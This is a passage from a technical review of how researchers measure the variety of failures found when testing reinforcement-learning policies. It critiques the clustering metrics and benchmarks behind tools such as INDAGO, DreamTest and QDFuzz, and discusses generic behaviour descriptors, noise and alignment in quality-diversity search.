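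The grouping also depends on the recorded signal. INDAGO records only the humanoid's height, so a forward fall and a backward fall at the same moment look almost the same.

### Starting situations and behaviour

Biagiola and Tonella apply the procedure twice, once to the failing test cases to measure input diversity and once to the recorded runs to measure output diversity. Both times, they pool the failures from all the search methods before forming the groups, so every method is measured against the same groups.

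INDAGO itself uses the log of the policy's training. A neural network learns from the log which starting situations tend to end in failure, and a search then looks for situations with a high predicted probability of failure, without running the simulator. Only the 100 test cases that the search proposes are actually run. The tasks are to park a car, to keep a humanoid robot upright and to drive a car along a winding track. The table compares two versions of the search, both of which start from failures in the training log. Hill climbing improves one test case step by step, and the genetic algorithm recombines a whole population. The figures are averages over ten repeats:

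| Task | Search | Failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | genetic algorithm | 27 | 2% | 29% |
| Parking | hill climbing | 13 | 93% | 59% |
| Driving | genetic algorithm | 42 | 98% | 13% |
| Driving | hill climbing | 11 | 84% | 87% |

On the driving task, the genetic algorithm's failures were spread almost evenly across the groups of tracks, but most of the cars followed similar paths when they failed. Hill climbing found about a quarter as many failures, but the cars' paths were much more varied. A tester who looked only at the tracks would have preferred the genetic algorithm for both the number and the variety of its failures.

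The share of occupied groups is less informative here because there were few groups. With only two groups, a single failure occupies half of them. On the parking task, random testing found about one failure per repeat and occupied 55 per cent of the input groups on average. A method that picked the most promising of many random test cases found 13 and occupied 50 per cent.

### A search with diversity as a second goal

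*The Pursuit of Diversity*, by Antony Bartlett, Cynthia Liem and Annibale Panichella, extends the tool to INDAGO-Nexus, which has two goals. For a test case e and the set E of test cases it has already selected, it maximises

- s(e), the predicted probability that the policy fails from e, and
- Div(e, E), the distance of e from the test cases in E.

The two goals usually conflict, so the search keeps every test case that can't improve on one goal without losing on the other. At the end of each round it selects one of them, either the one with the highest predicted probability of failure or the "knee point", which offers the best compromise. Bartlett and his co-authors tried both selection rules with two distance measures and two evolutionary algorithms, which made eight versions.

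They compared one version, which uses the knee point, with INDAGO's genetic algorithm on the same three tasks. The table shows medians of 50 repeats:

| Task | Method | Groups of trajectories | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INDAGO | 5 | 0% | 49% |
| Parking | INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 64% | 62% |
| Driving | INDAGO | 3 | 62% | 34% |
| Driving | INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |
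| Humanoid | INDAGO | 1 | 29% | 0% |
| Humanoid | INDAGO-Nexus | 1 | 0% | 0% |

On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 against 14.5), but they fell into more groups. On the driving task, it found 83 per cent more groups and took 67 per cent less time to reach its first failure. The humanoid task produced only one or two failures per repeat, too few to draw conclusions about diversity.

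The gain on the driving task is less certain than the medians suggest. The middle half of the repeats spans six groups, which is more than the median. The comparison also leaves out INDAGO's hill climber, whose failures were more varied than the genetic algorithm's in the 2023 experiments. Bartlett and his co-authors chose the genetic algorithm because it had found the most failures, but the hill climber would have been a stronger baseline for comparing diversity.

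Their other results also show that extra failures can add little variety. On the driving task, one of the two evolutionary algorithms found 50 failures in 6 groups in the version that always took the most probable failure, and 30 failures in 5 groups in the knee-point version.

### Counting at every level of detail

All these counts depend on a single choice of k. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by grouping the failures 39 times, once for each k from 2 to 40, and reporting the number of occupied groups each time.

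Their tool, DreamTest, also learns from the training log, but it predicts each step of a run instead of only whether the run will fail. They tested it on parking, humanoid and driving tasks like INDAGO's, and let each method run 50 test cases in the simulator. They counted a failure only if its test case was not already recorded as a failure in the training log. Without this rule, a search that starts from known failures can score well by repeating them. On the driving task, for instance, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures, of which 33 were exact repeats.

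When the search ranked 3,000 random test cases and ran the top 50, DreamTest occupied the most groups for almost every k. On the driving task, however, several other methods occupied more groups when k was small, and DreamTest led only when k was large.

This pattern may reflect the number of failures more than their variety. In that task, DreamTest found an average of 12.2 new failures per repeat, and the next best method found 6.8. A method with 7 failures can't occupy more than 7 groups, however varied the failures are. If two methods drew their failures at random from the same 40 equally common kinds, 12 failures would occupy 10.5 groups on average, and 7 would occupy 6.5. With only two kinds, both methods would almost always occupy both groups. So as k grows, the number of occupied groups approaches the number of failures. The results for small k are better evidence of variety, and in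 driving they favour the other methods.

Xu and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of failures from each method, and they acknowledge that groups of trajectories are only proxies for distinct faults.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

The largest comparison of this kind is the July 2026 benchmark by Kang and colleagues, whose crash counts for CARLA showed how little the number of failures reveals about their variety. The 12-hour experiments also covered two simpler tasks, and the policies under test were fairly robust:

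| Task | A run fails if | Failure rate on random test cases | Second policy's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | the car doesn't reach the flag in 200 steps | 1.1% | 0% |
| Bipedal Walker | the robot falls within 300 steps | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | the car collides or doesn't arrive in 200 steps | 7.2% | 2.5% |

A crash counts only if the second policy succeeds from the same start.

QDFuzz is the benchmark's name for the quality diversity method of Mazouni and colleagues. MDPFuzz is the updated version from *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. The last two columns of this table refer to Bipedal Walker:

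| Method | Crashes, Mountain Car | Crashes, Bipedal Walker | Groups of test cases | Groups of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

On Bipedal Walker, MDPFuzz found 63 per cent more crashes than QDFuzz, but QDFuzz's crashes formed more groups of trajectories. Although QDFuzz is designed to find varied behaviour, its crashes formed only 0.6 more groups than those from random testing run for the same length of time. That difference is too small to mean much, because each method's result varied by about two groups between repeats.

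The benchmark's results table shows that SeqDivFuzz's trajectories on Bipedal Walker form only 2 groups. The text reports 8 groups, the highest output diversity, but 8 is the table's count for groups of test cases. Only the CARLA results therefore support the general conclusion that SeqDivFuzz is good at uncovering varied crash behaviour, and even there it came second to G-Model and its count varied widely between repeats.

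The grouping procedure probably explains some of these numbers. The benchmark reports 36 average group counts, one for each combination of six methods, three tasks and two kinds of diversity. Twenty are exactly 2.0, the lowest value the procedure can return. On Bipedal Walker, the three methods with more than 7,000 crashes have 13 to 16 groups of trajectories, and the three with 1,050 or fewer have 2. A small sample may contain too few of the rarer kinds of crashes for them to form their own groups. One could check this by drawing 97 crashes from every method and grouping them again.

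Kang and colleagues also don't state whether the methods share the same groups, but they seem to have grouped each method's crashes separately. With shared groups, a method could have reached only one of them, yet no average is below 2. If the groupings are separate, the 16 groups from QDFuzz and the 16 from random testing may cover the same falls or entirely different ones, and one method's groups may be much broader than another's.

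Kang and colleagues also found that crashes from different methods rarely shared a starting situation. They infer that the methods uncover distinct crash behaviours and recommend combining the methods. But different starts can lead to the same fall, so checking this inference would require grouping the trajectories from all the methods together.

### Hours or tests

A limit of 12 hours rewards methods that run many tests. On Bipedal Walker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests in that time, MDPFuzz 359,000 and QDFuzz 132,000. The order changes if one asks how many crashes each method found per 100 tests:

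| Method | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1.31 | 3.32 | 15.19 |
| QDFuzz | 1.20 | 5.56 | 9.02 |
| G-Model | 0.49 | 1.04 | 7.92 |
| Random testing | 0.91 | 1.81 | 6.61 |
| CureFuzz | 1.21 | 1.14 | 6.33 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.21 | 1.32 | 3.81 |

If every method had stopped after 132,000 tests on Bipedal Walker and had found crashes at its average rate, MDPFuzz would have found about 4,400 and random testing about 2,400, compared with QDFuzz's 7,330. On Mountain Car, random testing ranks second when methods are compared per hour but fifth when they are compared per test.

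QDFuzz's extra time per test matters less when the simulator is slow. On Bipedal Walker, a test took about 0.10 seconds with random testing and 0.33 seconds with QDFuzz, so QDFuzz spent most of its time on work that random testing doesn't do. In CARLA, the figures were about 18 and 20 seconds. With a slow simulator or a real robot, the total time depends mainly on the number of tests, and a descriptor that takes a fraction of a second to compute adds very little.

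CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did not use their full 12 hours. They discard test cases quickly, and ran out of them within four hours on Mountain Car and eight hours on Bipedal Walker. CureFuzz's count on Bipedal Walker was 1,000 in every repeat, the same as the number of test cases it started with, so it may have stopped at one crash for each.

When Xu and colleagues allowed 50 tests, MDPFuzz found less than one new failure on average in parking and driving, while the best version of DreamTest found more than 12 in each. But DreamTest first has to learn from the training log, and with hill climbing it took 30 to 40 hours to complete 50 driving tests.

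*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports both the number of tests and the time taken. It presents PRT, a method that spreads test cases evenly over the possible starting states but prioritises those that look hardest. On Mountain Car, PRT needed an average of 444 tests to find its first failure and MDPFuzz needed 96, but PRT was faster, taking 2.2 seconds against 4.7 for MDPFuzz.

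### Do the groups match root causes?

The evidence that groups of trajectories correspond to different mistakes comes mainly from four falls that Kang and colleagues examined with heatmaps: two forward falls from one group and two backward falls from another. They conclude only that the groups reflect the variety of crashes "to some degree".

Even this may overstate the result, because the researchers compared only one of the 120 possible pairs among the sixteen groups. Forward and backward falls are also the easiest kind to tell apart, and the mean hull angle would probably be enough to separate them. It is harder to tell whether two groups of forward falls come from two mistakes or from one mistake at different speeds, and whether a single group mixes several mistakes. To find out, researchers could plant known faults in a policy and check whether the failures from each fault are grouped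 together.

The repair experiments in the same benchmark offer an indirect test. If more groups meant more distinct mistakes, crashes from many groups should make better training material. Kang and colleagues trained the Bipedal Walker policy further on each method's crashes, using the same amount of data each time, and then let all six methods test the result again. The table shows how the number of crashes changed under three of them:

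| Crashes used for repair | Groups of trajectories | Tested by random testing | Tested by MDPFuzz | Tested by QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% |
| Random testing | 15.8 | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% |
| QDFuzz | 16.4 | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% |
| G-Model | 2.0 | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% |

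The number of trajectory groups has no clear relation to the benefit of training on the crashes. SeqDivFuzz's crashes formed only two groups of trajectories, but only training on them lowered the number of crashes under all six methods. QDFuzz's crashes formed the most groups, and the policy trained on them crashed more often under random testing and MDPFuzz. Perhaps the variety of starting situations matters more for repair, since SeqDivFuzz had the most groups of test cases. But the benchmark doesn't report how much the repair results varied between repeats, so chance could account for some of the differences.

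The table also weakens the case that quality diversity is especially useful for repair. Kang and colleagues report a 41.5 per cent gain for QDFuzz, the largest of the six methods when each tests its own repair. But QDFuzz found fewer crashes in the policies repaired with crashes from SeqDivFuzz, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or random testing than in those repaired with its own. The large gain therefore seems to come from using QDFuzz as the test rather than from the quality of its crashes.

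### Judging a search in its own space

The repair figure is circular because its measure of success is tied to the method under comparison. Cell counts are also circular when the cells guided the search, as they did for MAP-Elites in the 2024 experiments by Mazouni and colleagues.

Suppose that lander failures differ in where the craft touches down and which way it tips over. A search that uses touchdown position as its descriptor finds ten failures at ten positions, all tipping left. A second search finds ten failures at three positions, half tipping left and half tipping right. The first search finds more kinds of failure if they are grouped by position (ten against three), but the second finds more if they are grouped by tipping direction (two against one). Both counts are correct, but counting by position favours the first search because it was designed to find failures at different positions.

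Circularity can also work against quality diversity. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* scores methods by the entropy of their test cases, estimated from the distance between each test case and its tenth-nearest neighbour. PRT, which is designed to spread test cases evenly over the starting situations, scored highest in every task. The quality diversity method scored far below random testing. In Cart Pole, the gap implies that its test cases were typically about a third as far from their tenth-nearest neighbours as random ones were. The method therefore concentrated on a few regions of starting situations, but this entropy doesn't measure how varied the policy's behaviour was.

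Grouping trajectories after the search is fairer, as long as the search never used those trajectories. INDAGO-Nexus meets this condition for its main result, a count of trajectory groups, because its search compares only starting situations. Its input entropy is closer to circular, because the search rewards distance between test cases. But on the driving task, output entropy doubled while input entropy fell slightly, so the gain in varied behaviour did not simply reflect more varied test cases.

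It is hard to tell how independent the measure was of QDFuzz's own descriptors. Kang and colleagues grouped runs by sequences of positions and movements. If QDFuzz's descriptor on Bipedal Walker was the mean distance and mean hull angle used in the 2024 experiments, it summarised much the same information, which would give QDFuzz an advantage. But Kang and colleagues don't list the behaviour spaces they used. They call QDFuzz's descriptors "manually engineered" and say they followed its developers' recommended settings. They cite as their source the 2026 paper by Mazouni and colleagues, which also proposes a generic space. The 2024 experiments did not include Mountain Car or CARLA, so there was no descriptor to copy from them for those tasks. We therefore can't tell from the 16.4 groups how a generic descriptor would have done.

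## Where task knowledge returns, and what generality costs

A generic descriptor uses the same rule in every task, but someone has to choose the rule. Two reasonable rules can differ on which runs count as alike, and choosing between them often requires knowledge of the task.

### Three runs on a small grid

Suppose a policy moves through a grid four cells wide and two high, with columns numbered 0 to 3 and rows 0 and 1. It chooses its actions partly at random, so it can act differently in the same cell. Here are three of its runs:

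- Run A starts at (0,0) and moves right, right, up. It visits (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1).
- Run B starts at (0,0) and moves up, right, right. It visits (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1).
- Run C starts at (1,0) and repeats A's moves. It visits (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (3,1).

Each run visits four cells, counting the start, so each of these cells has a share of 0.25 in the run's visit histogram. A and B have two cells in common. Each of the four cells that only one of them visits adds 0.25 to the sum of absolute differences, so their distance is 1.0. The distance between A and C is also 1.0, because they too have two cells in common.

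| Descriptor | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cell | same | different | different |
| Action counts | same | same | same |
| Action sequence | different | same | different |
| Visit histogram | distance 1.0 | distance 1.0 | distance 2.0 |

C is A's manoeuvre shifted by one cell, while B takes a different route to A's destination, yet their visit histograms are equally far from A's. The earth mover's distance from A's histogram is also the same for both, at 1.0, if moving a share of the visits by one cell adds that share to the distance. Counting pairs of cell and action does distinguish B from C. A and B have no pair in common, so they are 2.0 apart, while A and C have one of their three pairs in common and are 1.33 apart.

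The best grouping depends on what the cells stand for. If the grid is an empty floor, A and C are the same manoeuvre, and a tester would want them grouped together. If column 3 runs along a cliff edge, C carries a risk that A does not, and they should be kept apart. A tester who groups by action sequence has decided that location doesn't matter, and one who groups by final cell has decided that the route doesn't matter.

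### The choices inside a generic descriptor

A generic descriptor spares the tester from choosing features for each task but leaves several smaller decisions.

One choice that depends on task knowledge is what to record. The designers of Lunar Lander chose eight numbers to describe the craft, all relevant to landing, and a generic descriptor computed from these numbers benefits from that choice. If the state also contained the positions of 50 drifting clouds, most of the differences between runs would come from the clouds. Feiden and Garcke suggest that AURORA, which did badly in their comparison, might need a more focused selection of input data, more computing time or better settings. Selecting the data would require judging what matters in the task.

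Scaling determines how much each variable counts. Suppose a tester describes three crashes by horizontal position and tilt at touchdown, and measures their straight-line distance from crash P:

| Crash | Position | Tilt in radians | Distance from P, tilt in radians | Distance from P, tilt in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 22.9 |

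When one variable is measured in radians, P's nearest neighbour is R, which tips the other way. Converting that variable to degrees changes the nearest neighbour to Q, which tips the same way as P but at a different place, even though the crashes themselves are the same.

Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the units, but the result depends on which runs the tester recorded. If most runs are steady landings, the standard deviation might be 0.25 for position and 0.05 for tilt, so Q is 2 away from P and R is 8 away. If the record contains many crashes, the standard deviation of tilt might be 0.4, so R is 1 away and becomes P's nearest neighbour again.

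The number and placement of bins matter in the same way. Suppose the tester divides the small grid into four bins instead of eight. If each bin covers two neighbouring cells in a row (columns 0 and 1, or columns 2 and 3), C is 0.5 away from A and B is 1.0 away. If each bin covers a whole column, B is 0.5 away and C is 1.0 away. Both are generic four-bin histograms, but switching between them reverses which run is closer to A.

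Cell centres are harder to place in a space with many dimensions. Feiden and Garcke point out that a descriptor made of many snapshots needs an estimate of the expected behaviour, or the centres will be in the wrong places. They limited themselves to ten snapshots per run because additional snapshots quickly reduced the number of filled cells and eventually reduced performance.

The tester also has to choose a distance measure, which can affect which runs count as similar. Suppose run D differs from a reference run by 0.3 in each of two bins, and run E differs from it by 0.08 in each of ten bins. D is closer by the sum of absolute differences (0.6 against 0.8), but E is closer by straight-line distance (0.25 against 0.42). If the tester uses only the cell number, these distances are lost. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent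 Search*, warn that this kind of encoding discards the relationships between cells.

The tester also has to choose how long to record each run, and this choice affects how different two behaviours appear. Suppose two landers follow completely different paths for 200 steps and then stand still on the same spot. If the tester stops recording after 250 steps, their histograms overlap by a fifth and are 1.6 apart. After 1,000 steps, they overlap by four fifths and are 0.4 apart. Stopping at touchdown would avoid this problem, but the tester would need a task-specific rule for detecting touchdown.

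*SETBVE* (2025), a paper on exploring the boundaries of software behaviour, argues that this freedom is an advantage because testers can customise the behaviour space to suit different goals. One tester may want to cover many input characteristics, while another may use fewer and look for the greatest variety in outputs. But the freedom is useful only if testers know which goal each setting serves. Otherwise, the default settings determine which goal they pursue.

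### When one run is not enough

If the environment or the policy is random, the same start can give a different descriptor in every run. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, therefore treat a solution's descriptor and reward as probability distributions instead of fixed values. A tester can estimate the mean descriptor by averaging n runs. If the runs have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of this average is

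σ/√n,

so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Suppose a lander's touchdown position has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs from the same start. The cells are 0.04 wide, as in one of the Lunar Lander grids, and the true mean lies in the middle of a cell. If the errors follow a bell curve, a budget of 5,000 runs gives the tester these options:

| Runs per test case | Typical error | Chance of the right cell | Number of test cases |
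|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8% | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 16% | 1,250 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 38% | 200 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 68% | 50 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 95% | 12 |

These chances are for position alone, and a second noisy variable would lower them further. With one run per test case, ten copies of the same start would fill about eight cells on average and look like eight kinds of behaviour. With 100 runs per test case, most test cases would be in the right cell, but the tester could try only 50 test cases. Larger cells would reduce the problem but merge more behaviours.

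Noise can also remove real variety from an archive. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) explains that a single evaluation can put a solution in the wrong cell, so the archive covers less of the behaviour space than it appears to. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor reports three. It is faster than robots that really walk on three legs, so it takes their cell, and the archive ends up without a true three-legged walk.

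Noisy rewards cause a related problem because, in testing, each cell keeps the start with the lowest observed reward. Suppose ten starts fall in one cell, and the policy's reward from each has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The lowest of the ten observed rewards will be about 23 on average. A start with a true mean of 60 will usually have a higher observed reward than that, so the cell won't keep it, even though the policy does worse from there.

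This matters less if the tester only wants examples of failure, since a crash under one random seed is still a real crash.

QD researchers deal with noise in several ways. The simplest is to run every solution a fixed number of times and average the results. Flageat and Cully list three drawbacks: it takes many runs, the number of runs has to be chosen well, and it doesn't favour solutions that behave consistently. Averaging can also limit exploration, because it rejects fragile solutions that might have led to better ones.

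Other methods repeat only the promising solutions. A repeated solution may turn out to belong in a different cell, so these methods keep several candidates per cell to replace any that move. Extract-ME, the method in *Extract-QD Framework*, uses a quarter of its runs to repeat solutions from the archive, or 32 in a round of 128, and the rest to try new ones. It did at least as well as the best existing method on every task in a standard set of benchmarks, while the ranking of the earlier methods changed from task to task. A tester could use it with a fixed budget, since the number of runs per round doesn't grow with the archive.

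Checking the final archive can take more runs than the search. Flageat and Cully run every stored solution 512 times, take the median descriptor and reward, and use these to place the solutions in a new grid. For a full grid of 2,500 cells, this would take 1.28 million runs. At about 18 seconds per run, as in Kang and colleagues' CARLA experiments, it would take one simulator nearly nine months.

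Even an exact average can describe a behaviour that the policy never shows. Macé, Boige and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, measure consistency by the "policy spread", the mean distance between the descriptors of all pairs of K runs:

ψ = the mean, over all pairs i < j, of dist(bᵢ, bⱼ)

If a lander touches down at −0.5 in two runs and at 0.5 in two others, its mean position is 0. Four of the six pairs of runs are 1 apart and the other two are 0 apart, so the spread is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. A lander that always touches down at 0 has the same mean but a spread of 0.

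Macé and colleagues select consistent policies by replacing a stored policy only if the new one has both a higher reward and a lower spread. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) describes a variant that ignores the reward and always prefers the more reproducible solution. ARIA, the method in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023), modifies the solutions in a finished archive so that they repeat their behaviour more reliably. According to Flageat and colleagues, ARIA needs about ten times as many evaluations as other methods.

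Preferring consistency makes sense when building a collection of dependable robot controllers. In testing, it would favour starts from which the policy always crashes over starts from which it crashes one time in three. Repeatable crashes are easier to debug, but the archive would lose the intermittent ones.

The amount of variation, which can itself serve as a descriptor, is also hard to measure with few runs. For values that follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from 5 runs has a typical error of about 35 per cent. The error falls to 24 per cent with 10 runs and to 10 per cent with 51. A tester who uses variation as a descriptor therefore needs wide cells or many repeats. Low noise alone is not enough, because a descriptor as stable as AutoQD's may barely distinguish the runs of one policy.

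### Alignment with failure

Repeated runs make a descriptor more precise without making it relevant. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) examined how the success of a quality diversity search depends on "alignment" between the descriptor and the measure of quality. A longer follow-up, *Quality Diversity* (2016), defines alignment as the degree to which finding new behaviour also tends to lead to better performance.

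The 2016 experiments compared two descriptors on simulated robots that had to find their way through mazes with dead ends. One was the robot's final position, which is highly aligned because a search that keeps finding new end points will eventually reach the goal. The other was the direction the robot mostly faced during each fifth of the run. Four directions over five parts give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a robot can produce all of them without leaving a dead end.

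In the two harder mazes, each method had a million evaluations and 20 repeats. The searches that used only direction all made less progress towards the goals than a plain search for reward, while those that used final position, alone or with direction, all made more. In the hardest maze, only one of the direction-based methods found any solutions, and it found two in 20 repeats.

A full archive can still contain many poor solutions. In one repeat on the easiest maze, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 direction cells but scored only 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000 points, because many cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end. *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) likewise found that the standard QD score does not reliably predict whether a search will solve a maze.

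If the aim is to find failures, a descriptor is aligned when its unusual values tend to occur in failing runs. This seems to be true of some feature pairs for Bipedal Walker but not others. The mazes had a single measure of success, but a tester also wants to separate different kinds of failure. Total reward can't always do this, even though it is perfectly aligned in the 2016 sense, because different mistakes can earn the same reward.

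A descriptor for fault diversity therefore has to give different values to failures with different causes and similar values to failures with the same cause. Pugh and colleagues did not study the second requirement, but it follows from the purpose of the test. It is also why simply recording everything doesn't help. Suppose one variable differs by 1 between two causes, and 20 irrelevant variables vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two failures with the same cause are then typically √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, and two with different causes are √11 ≈ 3.32 apart. With only one irrelevant variable, the distances are 0.71 and 1.22, and the causes are much easier to tell apart.

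One objection is that testers cannot choose the relevant variable without already knowing the failures. A tester who expects landers to tip over will record the tilt and find many ways of tipping over. If the policy also fails by switching rapidly between two engines until it drifts off the screen, the tilt may not reveal it. *Quality Diversity* acknowledges that alignment is difficult to measure in advance, but suggests two signs of it: each behaviour goes with a narrow range of rewards, and similar behaviours have similar best rewards.

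It also proposes checking whether novelty search with a candidate descriptor solves the task better than a plain search for reward. If it does, the descriptor is probably aligned. A tester could adapt this check by running novelty search and random testing for a few hundred tests each and comparing how many failures they find. This requires a test oracle but no theory of what causes the failures. It would show whether the descriptor leads the search to failures, but not whether it separates them.

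A tester can also use more than one descriptor. In the 2016 experiments, one version of MAP-Elites kept one grid for final position and another for direction, chose equal numbers of parents from both, and tried to place each new solution in each grid. The best combinations of descriptors had or tied for the highest scores for quality and diversity of any method in all three mazes, although searches that used only final position tended to solve more of the harder mazes. Separate grids also need far fewer cells than a joint grid, since two 50 by 50 grids have 5,000 cells in total, while a joint grid with all four variables would have 6.25 million.

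For testing, one grid could record features of the failures that developers already expect, and the other could use a generic descriptor to capture failures they don't expect. The maze experiments make this worth trying, but they searched for controllers, so it is not yet known whether using two grids helps find different failures of a fixed policy.

### Comparing the families

The tester's access to the policy often limits the choice of descriptor before alignment is considered. Mazouni and colleagues (2024) assumed that the tester can set the simulator's starting state and random seed but can't inspect the policy or the simulator, so descriptors can't use action probabilities, value estimates or internal activations. The table gives the number of runs per test case, and methods that use one run need more if the tester wants to average out randomness.

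| Family | Required access | Design knowledge | Run cost | Readability | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | states or other simulator values | high: variables, timing, ranges and special cases | one run | high | anything the designer left out |
| Spread of repeated runs | outcomes of runs | low: which outcome to compare, and how many runs | several runs | medium | different mistakes with the same spread |
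| Differences between policies | several good policies and their observations | low to medium: which policies to include | one run per policy | low | mistakes specific to the policy under test |
| Entropy and certainty | action probabilities | low: which measure to use and over which steps | none for the starting state, otherwise one run | medium | which action the policy preferred |
| Visit histograms and occupancy features | states, and usually actions | medium: scaling, bins or similarity width, run length | one run | low to medium | order of events and brief mistakes |
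| Abstract states from value estimates | the policy's value for every action | medium: step size | one run, plus earlier recorded runs | low without further analysis | causes with similar expected rewards, and states missing from the earlier runs |
| Novelty scores | sequences of states | medium: thresholds and model settings | one run | low | how two equally unusual runs differ |
| Learned codes | states, images or internal activations | medium: what to record, code length and training | one run, plus training data | low | rare failures, and comparisons over time if the encoder changes |
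| Groups formed after testing | recorded signals from the failing runs | medium: signals, run length and number of groups | no additional runs | low until someone replays the runs | kinds of failure that the search never found |
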